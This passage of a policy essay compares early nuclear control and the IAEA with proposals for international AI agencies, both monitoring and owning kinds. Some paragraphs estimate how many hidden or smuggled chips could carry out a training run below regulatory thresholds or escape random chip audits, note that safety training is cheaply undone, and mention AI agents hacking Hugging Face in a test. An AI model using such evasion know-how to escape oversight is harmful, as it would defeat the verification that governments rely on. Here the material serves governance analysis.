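Allan McKnight, the IAEA's first Inspector General, thought that Baruch's 1946 plan put control first and added the sharing of science, whereas Eisenhower's 1953 plan was "a proposal for promotion of peaceful uses, with control as an adjunct". Ozga, who quotes McKnight, attributes the emphasis on promotion partly to unequal treatment. Only countries that received aid had to accept inspection, so suppliers needed to make the aid attractive.

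Publicity was another reason. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, describes the peaceful atom as an instrument of American foreign policy, meant to win "hearts and minds". The United States had been using nuclear technology this way since the late 1940s, before Eisenhower's speech, by sending radioactive isotopes to friendly countries for research and medicine. But officials did not always put publicity first. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, wanted small power reactors to serve as an atomic Marshall Plan for the world, and Touran notes that the AEC and the State Department stalled until the idea was abandoned.

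Other governments had their own reasons for joining. *The Atomic Marshall Plan*, a study of British diplomacy, finds that Britain mainly wanted to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and moved from enthusiasm for the agency to grudging acceptance. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* says that Moscow hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear work. Moscow therefore had reason to side with India and other developing countries against safeguards.

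Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all valued the agency largely for purposes other than control, and the Cold War would have given them most of those purposes even without the Baruch Plan. India and France resisted controls that would bind them more tightly than the nuclear powers, and their objection did not depend on the events of 1946 either. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* treats the founding as a great success of cooperation during a period of intense tension. That is fair, and the weak duties of membership help explain the success, since rivals could join without giving up much.

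### A different first proposal

A bolder offer in 1946 would have had to settle whether American disarmament or international control came first, a dispute that Ozga calls a catch-22. She also criticises the American plan for being vague about when the United States would share its knowledge of bomb-making, which gave the country an advantage for an unlimited period.

Fixed dates would have been a better test of Soviet intentions, but few people in Washington wanted to offer them. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Williams (2005) quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Williams also thinks Stalin would have rejected any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might preserve the American lead. The two explanations support each other, because American confidence in the monopoly gave Stalin another reason to end it.

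A more modest proposal, limited to inspection, might have done slightly better. But even after the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection in 1947, Goldschmidt put the chance of an agreement at only about one in fifty. Soviet delegates also said that inspectors must not interfere in industries unconnected with atomic energy, where a state can hide a bomb plant. Eisenhower later asked for much less than Baruch and set aside the question of inspecting the Soviet Union, but Moscow still took nineteen months to agree to negotiate on the agency's statute.

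An early treaty based on inspection would probably have resembled the IAEA more than the Atomic Development Authority. It could have brought inspectors into plants sooner, which would have mattered for countries such as India. It would not have given an international body ownership of anything, and governments that disliked inspection would have had the same reasons to limit inspections.

### The spread of weapons capability

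Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that the United States not only accepted a weak agency but also helped other countries towards the bomb while controls were still missing. The Wilson Center's *Atomizing Iran* notes that this help included training as well as exports. The charge does not depend on hindsight, since the AEC's own task force had admitted that American salesmanship paid little attention to diversion.

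Defenders can reply that much of the knowledge would have spread anyway, because no American policy could have stopped the Soviet Union or France from releasing it. Ozga describes a race to declassify in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union released information to avoid falling behind in propaganda, and France, which had failed to get close cooperation from the United States, released its own to push Washington into greater openness.

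The reply is weaker for fuel, equipment and training, which a supplier can refuse, than for cases where the most dangerous technology came from elsewhere. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor, for example, but Iran got its early centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, a study of the lessons of IAEA safeguards, treats safeguards as essential to civil nuclear trade, with no acceptable substitute short of some form of international ownership, but this does not answer the complaint that the exports came first.

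### Which limits go back to 1946

If governments had adopted the Baruch Plan, they would not have needed the IAEA in its present form. It is more useful to ask which of the IAEA's limits governments would have insisted on in almost any agreement they were willing to sign.

| Limit | Main causes | Link to 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and companies own the plants | Governments built national industries before agreeing on control | Strong |
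| Nuclear powers are largely exempt | They refused inspection and already had bombs that nobody could fully account for | Partial |
| Safeguards began after exports | Suppliers competed, and Eisenhower wanted quick results | Weak |
| Countries keep plutonium for their own plans | India resisted, with Soviet support | Weak |
| Inspectors have little power to search | Governments guarded their sovereignty and industrial secrets | Weak |
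| Permanent members can veto punishment | The Soviet Union insisted on the veto in both negotiations | Weak |

The Baruch Plan's failure best explains the lack of international ownership, because the chance to establish it was brief and passed as more countries built nuclear industries and the Soviet Union made its own bombs. The failure explains less about why the nuclear powers are exempt, since the United States would not give up its bombs before controls worked, even when it had only a few.

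Ozga argues that governments later brought back some of the principles they had dropped. She derives twelve principles from the plans of the 1940s, including equal treatment, full knowledge of each country's nuclear work and a universal ban on nuclear explosives. The IAEA looks like a failure when judged by all twelve, but this is a hard standard because they describe control in a world without nuclear weapons, and governments gave the agency a narrower task.

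The principles that returned mostly concern inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought safeguards on whole countries, and the Additional Protocol gave inspectors the environmental sampling that the AEC had wanted in 1955. Governments have found it easier to strengthen inspection than to reverse national ownership. No government has handed its enrichment plants to an international agency, and the five recognised nuclear powers still choose which of their plants the IAEA may inspect.

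## Proposals for an AI agency that monitors and for one that owns

Advocates of international control over artificial intelligence face the choice governments faced over atomic energy. They can ask for a monitoring agency, which inspects work that companies and states own, or an owning agency, which does the most dangerous work itself. Since 2023, people have proposed both kinds and several mixtures of the two.

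Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. To train one, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, to fit a huge body of text and other data. The computing power is called compute. Only a few companies can make the chips, and the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and because the weights are a file, a thief can copy them without removing the original.

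### What each agency would do

| | Monitoring agency | Owning agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Companies and governments; the agency keeps a register | The agency holds any stock large enough for frontier training |
| Who holds the weights | The developer, under security rules | The agency, which lets others use the models without copying them |
| Who may train the strongest models | Any developer that reports its plans and passes the tests | Only the agency |
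| Who inspects | The agency, or national regulators whose work it checks | The agency, mainly to find secret training elsewhere |
| Who punishes | Member governments, for example by cutting off chips | Member governments, for any large training run outside the agency |
| Who can veto | Any permanent member, if cases go to the Security Council | The same governments, and perhaps members of the agency's own board |

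An inspector needs to know which training runs matter before the models exist, but regulators often learn what a model can do only after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments therefore use compute as a rough guide to risk. The usual threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), about five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

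Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the time, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years. Newer chips are several times faster, so an agency would have to count computing power as well as chips.

Belfield also describes a way to look for undeclared training without reading a company's data. Auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not solve it in time may be busy with an unreported run. Suppose a company reports 100,000 chips as idle but trains a model on 10,000 of them. If auditors test 50 chips, the chance that they miss every busy one is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. The method works only on chips that the auditors know about, so a monitoring agency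 would need a register of chips.

An owning agency would need many of the same tools as a monitoring agency. It would have to find secret training runs, although it could treat any large run outside its own data centres as a violation, much as the consultants of 1946 would have treated an unauthorised mine. It would also have to keep its models' weights from leaking, which it could do by letting people send questions to a model and receive answers, as companies already do with customers.

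Under either kind of agency, the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based, could veto punishment in the Security Council. An owning agency would also need a board to decide which models to train and who may use them, and a veto on that board could stop the agency's work.

### Proposals for monitoring

The comparison with the IAEA became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other co-founders of OpenAI published the post *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would probably need something like an IAEA for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict releases. That last power would go beyond anything the IAEA has. Individual countries would still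 decide matters such as what an AI may say. The founders suggested that companies start meeting such requirements voluntarily and that governments follow with national rules.

Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. The one most like the IAEA, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. They also left open how to persuade countries to join.

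Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, answers that question with chips. His scheme has three layers:

1. Each government regulates its own developers. A company would notify the regulator before a frontier training run, and later might need its approval. Regulators would also set security rules, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a company may release a model.
2. An International AI Agency checks that these national systems work and brings them into line with one another. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and begin with joint testing before it tried inspections.
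3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system may not import the most advanced chips. Its members would first give every chip a unique identity and then track who holds it.

Belfield compares the third layer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the third layer would put more pressure on countries that stay out. India could stay out of the treaty and still build reactors, but few countries can make advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The countries that dominate those steps could punish a violator by refusing to sell, without asking the Security Council.

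The scheme depends on compute continuing to limit who can build the strongest models. Belfield expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, in data centres that draw 5 gigawatts. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that, so inspectors could concentrate on five to ten companies. He concedes that his plans would be much less persuasive if better algorithms cut the compute needed for training, or if developers learned to spread a run over many sites.

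In September 2026, two former leaders of institutions called for an international AI regime. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants that companies own. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Governments manage both of those risks mainly through shared rules and reporting, so the precedents fit monitoring better than ownership. In a 2024 statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson had already called for binding rules agreed by all countries. The statement followed an AI summit in Seoul, and she objected to leaving safety to voluntary deals between companies and a few governments.

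*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, also presents a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency as the next step. It appeals to fairness as well as safety, arguing that without deliberate governance a few countries and companies would keep most of the compute, data and skill.

### Proposals for ownership

The proposal closest to the Baruch Plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published in October 2023. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member governments would enforce a moratorium on such development by anyone else, jointly fund MAGIC, keep it highly secure and share the benefits.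 Others could still build AI systems for particular tasks. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium and what laws would enforce it. The same kind of question stopped the Baruch Plan talks in 1946.

A Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, divides AI by risk, much as the consultants of 1946 divided atomic work. In its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, it sorts AI into four levels:

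| Level | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Low risk | No internationally coordinated rules |
| Higher risk | Licences, under common safety standards |
| Very high risk | Development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Extreme risk to humanity | Prohibited until adequate safety measures exist |

A council would make the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, a separate agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. The laboratory would have a monopoly over only one level of risk, so much would depend on who decides that a model is very risky, and when. A developer may not know whether a model is very risky until after training it.

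Other joint projects would have several owners but no monopoly. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire strong models and give poorer countries access. They compare it to the IAEA's fuel bank and to the Atomic Development Authority. The fuel bank is the closer match because the Collaborative would mainly supply a technology that others could also make.

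Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies run frontier training together at secure sites. They would start with a pilot, gradually bring in the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than giant projects run by single companies or single states. But China would be outside it at first, and in that respect it is closer to the joint uranium purchases by the United States, Britain and Canada after 1946 than to the Baruch Plan.

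The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested a different kind of joint project at the UN on 22 September 2026. According to the Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), he asked states to pool money and compute to build a frontier open-source model, so that nobody has to become a vassal of the great powers. Developers of open-source models usually publish the weights, which anyone can then copy. Macron's partners would jointly own the means of making a powerful model but would have no control over who used it, and such control was the main purpose of international ownership in 1946.

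### Plan A and other mixtures

*Plan A* is harder to classify. *AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends a course for governments by telling a story in which it succeeds. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep their own chips and models. Dozens around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all move forward slowly.

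Plan A goes well beyond the IAEA in two ways. First, all AI research becomes public, so every government can check that every laboratory keeps within the agreed limits. Under INFCIRC/153, by contrast, the IAEA has to protect commercial secrets. Second, the countries accept what the forecasters call "mutually assured compute destruction". The name, adapted from the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, implies that a country that broke the deal would risk losing its data centres. On that reading, the great powers would punish violations themselves, and a Security Council veto would not protect a violator.

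The forecasters chose many companies over one project partly because they fear that a single company or group controlling the only superintelligent systems could in effect take over the world. A plan for an international monopoly would have to address the same concern.

The table lists the proposals in order, from those that leave most to companies and states to those that leave least.

| Proposal | Who trains the strongest models | What binds the others |
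|---|---|---|
| Macron's joint model | States that pool resources, alongside everyone else | Nothing |
| Ho and colleagues: standards body | Companies | International standards, possibly with monitoring |
| Belfield: agency and chip agreement | Companies with national approval | Loss of chip imports |
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Companies under an international authority | Audits and limits on release |
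| AI Futures Project: Plan A | Companies in many countries, working in public | Agreed limits and the threat to data centres |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | A joint laboratory, for very high-risk AI | Licences and a prohibition |
| MAGIC | The consortium alone | A worldwide moratorium |

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The UN already has two bodies for AI, but neither carries out inspections. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. That month the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told UN News (2026) that governments lacked the right tools, national or international. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote in September that self-regulation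 by companies was "nowhere near sufficient".

Alarm had grown over the summer. Aguirre (2026) writes in *Statement* that the UN panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls. He wants every country to license AI developers, halt work on AI that improves itself and bar companies that break the rules from its market. Governments could do this without an international agency.

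The closest thing to an official request for an agency is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published on 21 September 2026. They ask companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

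That request belongs at the monitoring end of the scale. If a developer crossed a threshold, the result would be a meeting, and the leaders do not mention licences, punishment or a joint laboratory. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, although others could still sign.

The next day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. According to the Korean report, he pointed to the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). By Aguirre's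 account, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, which is well short of the authority that OpenAI's founders had described in 2023.

President Trump had rejected the idea the day before. He told the General Assembly that the United States would refuse any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Department of Justice would monitor the technology instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

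The Trump administration controls chips on its own terms. In November it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is building its own industry, which he thought was many years behind. Belfield's agreement would also control access to chips, but would offer them to any country that accepted inspection. It would have less influence over China as Chinese factories caught up.

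China speaks more warmly of international governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to work through the UN on the main questions about AI's future, according to China Daily (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In July President Xi Jinping announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Xinhua's report, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), describes training places, application centres and weather-warning systems for developing countries. Xi asked for AI to be "secure and controllable", but in that account he did not offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspection. He also criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security, an apparent reference to American chip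 controls. The new organization seems to resemble the IAEA's promotional side more than its safeguards system.

The two governments have meanwhile made small agreements. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An incident channel could still be useful. It requires no inspectors and no surrender of secrets, so it is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than like safeguards.

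Other governments have gone ahead with shared testing. On 9 November, six of them (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration in Paris with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. The companies are to meet standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight from those authorities and independent evaluation. This arrangement is similar to the first layer of Belfield's scheme but has no international agency to check it.

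### Doubts about appetite and control

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, suggested an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* Two years later, in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, he explained why governments were unlikely to act. Power over AI had moved from public to private hands, most states were wary of regulating it for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the international system was bad at solving collective problems, as climate change showed. The more leverage a state had over AI companies, the less interest it had in regulating them. He thought a crisis might be needed to change this.

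The events of September 2026 mostly support his argument. The countries that called for a new institution are home to few of the leading developers, and the country that hosts most of them refused. China is a partial exception because it has leverage and says it is interested in UN governance, but it has not said what controls it would accept on itself. The hacking of Hugging Face may have been the kind of crisis Chesterman had in mind, though so far it has led to declarations and no treaty.

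Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that an agency could do the job even if governments wanted one. In the Lenta.ru news report *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls an IAEA for AI unlikely and says that verifying a comprehensive ban is "technically practically impossible". His reasons are that advanced work may be secret and that the technology has a great many users, often has both civil and military uses, spreads quickly, and can be built into many other systems. He adds that the Pentagon understands how hard AI is to control.

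Most of these difficulties concern finished models. An agency that checked only the largest training runs would have a narrower task, because it could look for data centres and chips instead of following every copy of a model. Secrecy would still be a problem, since a government training a model for its armed forces would have the same reason to turn inspectors away as it has at a weapons plant.

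## What the nuclear case does and does not show about the choice for AI

An agency that searched for data centres instead of copies of models would rely on chips much as the IAEA relies on uranium and plutonium. Arguments from nuclear history to AI also make other assumptions. Inspectors could do useful work without owning anything because they could measure the material, a state needed time to turn it into a bomb, and most governments gained something by letting them in. The United States proposed ownership while it was the only country with the bomb. AI may differ from nuclear energy on each of these points.

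### Chips and uranium

In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear material. They are separate objects, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel rods, without the weighing and sampling errors of a reprocessing plant. Few countries hold many of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, notes that hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

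The amount a violator needs is also less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's significant quantity is still 8 kg. The computation needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls as researchers improve training methods. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the usual regulatory threshold, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

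His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on this threshold had left the hacking of Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

A lower threshold makes it much easier to hide a run that crosses it. With 1,000 hidden H100 chips, a run of 10²⁶ would take almost eight years, but a run of 10²⁵ would take about 290 days. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ in less than two months.

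backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, calls Anthropic's figures bad news for any agreement that depends on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make all algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Each published advance makes a smaller cluster large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, he reckons that newer methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. That would take the smuggled chips about a year and a half.

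Compute also matters outside the final training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that pays for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research turns into better software:

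progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI systems did ten times as much research work on the same chips, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If a regulator also cut research compute to a tenth, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast. These figures rest on assumed exponents, but the general point is plausible because researchers with many ideas still need chips to test them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help more in larger runs. In his invented example, one method raises efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A small hidden project could therefore copy a large laboratory's methods but gain less from them.

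Chips are still worth counting, but a monitoring agency would have to look at much more than the largest runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what else the agency might record: how a company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check these figures.

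Advocates of international ownership can reply that a company with 100,000 chips could hide a dangerous run among its ordinary work unless an international agency ran every large cluster. But as dangerous runs come to need less computing, the agency would have to take over more ordinary computing. The Atomic Development Authority would have faced a similar expansion once scientists gave up on denatured fuel.

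### Models that are already out

American officials gave up on verifying abolition because they could not establish how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Past AI training is even harder to account for. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in a plant's accounts, but an inspector who checked a file of model weights after a theft would find nothing missing. The stolen copy can also be copied any number of times.

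Developers have themselves published the weights of many models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed commercial model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The real gap may be longer, because companies may reach a score privately before they release a model. But unless developers stop publishing weights, an agency that restricted a given level of capability could expect to lose control of it within months.

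Safety training in a published model gives little protection. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban could not have recalled copies of Chinese models.

The position today is less hopeless than the superpowers' was in the 1950s, for two reasons. Published models soon fall behind, so they matter less to a race between governments, although they can still help a criminal. The largest ones also need many chips to run, though smaller versions work on ordinary computers. AEC analysts thought inspectors could control current plutonium production even after losing track of past production. An AI agency could similarly start with future training runs.

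The possibility of copying a trained model favours ownership. An inspector who arrives after a training run cannot check that nobody has kept a copy, so control has to begin when training does. The UN Plan controlled plutonium this way, giving the Authority title to it from the start.

However, an owner's files can also be stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the security level at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a laboratory planning to lead in secret should expect rivals close behind, because spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. An international laboratory would also employ people from the governments most interested in copying its work.

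### Whether detection leaves time to act

The IAEA inspects separated plutonium monthly, but that schedule would not work for AI. A company with 29,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in ten days, between two visits. Its staff could then copy the weights and start using the model almost immediately.

Monitoring would have to be continuous, which the Soviet delegate refused in 1947 because he thought it would turn into management. The superpowers later accepted some continuous monitoring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first START treaty, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, let each side keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock to check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic inspections, which Russia stopped allowing in 2022. Remote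 checks on chips might be easier to accept because nobody has to live at the plant, but governments would still have to allow them.

Governments also respond slowly. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council three and a half years after the exposure of Natanz. If open AI models trail the frontier by about four months, that delay was about ten times as long as they take to catch up. The frontier is also moving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025.

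The penalty in Belfield's scheme, a halt to chip exports, would not stop a country from finishing a run on chips it already has. Gomes suggests building controls into the chips so that they can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. The consultants of 1946 had a similar hope when they proposed denatured fuel. The approach may work better for chips, since engineers design them, while the properties of uranium are fixed, but millions of existing chips lack these features.

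An owning agency could act faster against its own staff, because it could shut down a data centre without first proving a violation. But if a government seized the building, the agency would have less warning than the Atomic Development Authority would have had. A government that seized a nuclear plant would still have needed months to make a bomb, while one that seized an AI laboratory would get working chips and finished models.

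### What governments would get in return

Uranium drew few countries to the IAEA once it was plentiful and rival suppliers offered easier terms. Access to chips is a stronger attraction, at least for now. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Wasil and colleagues find that benefit-sharing is a common incentive in security agreements, including the ban on chemical weapons.

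But the countries that most want chips are not the ones that train the strongest models. The United States designs its own chips, and China is building an industry to replace imports. Published weights also weaken the offer, because a government can download a model a few months behind the best without accepting any inspection. Such weights could undercut an AI agency much as British fuel sales without safeguards undercut American sales. Gomes warns that limiting access without offering an alternative sends users to smugglers and unmonitored providers.

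The United States and China would need a reason connected to their own security to agree on AI. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will agree on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

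Even then, inspection carries risks for the inspected country. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a scheme open enough to reassure the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret programme would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. They find it hard to imagine a level of access that would have satisfied both governments.

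A milder version of this trade-off has already appeared at Anthropic, which volunteered for scrutiny. The company gave METR's assessors access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessors had still seen the redacted evidence and could publish their main conclusions. In an international agency, however, assessors would report to a board that included rival governments. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons partly to protect commercial secrets.

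Ownership would remove some of this conflict, because members would share the agency's research instead of hiding it from inspectors. But they would first have to hand over the secrets they are unwilling to show inspectors.

### Acting before a second power catches up

Officials in Washington did not think they were short of time during the four years of American monopoly after Hiroshima, a period that advocates of quick action often treat as a missed opportunity. Many officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race, and few looked beyond about a decade. Zaidi and Dafoe quote General Groves, who called the contrast between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation" in 1948, the year before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

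No country has a comparable monopoly on AI. Raschka measured a three-month gap between the best American models and a Chinese model that anyone can download. If control depended on acting while one country was years ahead, it would already be too late.

But the history only weakly supports that condition, because the Baruch Plan failed while the United States still had its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power, both nuclear and conventional, among the few changes that might have made agreement possible, since a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find. A country that is ahead wants to keep its lead until controls work, and the country behind has to reveal its weaknesses first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote in 1946 that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both at the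 start.

The same dispute could arise over chips, where the American lead is much larger than in models. An agency would probably begin by registering chips. The United States would then learn how many China had smuggled or made for itself, while China would mostly learn what it could already estimate. A fairer first stage might have both sides open a few large data centres to inspectors, or agree to test each other's released models, before either reveals its whole stock of chips.

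Waiting for equality also has drawbacks. By the time the superpowers were ready to bargain, neither could account for the other's plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little value once it can survive a first strike and retaliate, while nobody can see a similar plateau for AI. If AI systems take over AI research, a three-month lead could become decisive, and both governments might be unwilling to stop at parity.

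### Starting weak and strengthening later

Belfield answers many of these difficulties by proposing to start small. He notes that the IAEA's safeguards also began narrow and are now extensive and widely respected. Each step in his plan, from joint testing to inspections of data centres, would give governments the evidence about risks that they would need before accepting the next step.

He also points out that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA, but membership is weaker evidence than it looks because a country can join without accepting any inspection.

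The agency's powers grew slowly, with the Additional Protocol coming 36 years after the agency's first rules, and only because of the discovery in Iraq. None of the added powers involved ownership, so the IAEA is not a precedent for gradually building an AI agency with ownership powers.

An agency may also fail to grow at all. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system and still has none. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union, while a party to the convention, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Anyone who argues from the IAEA alone is relying on a case in which a weak beginning turned out fairly well.

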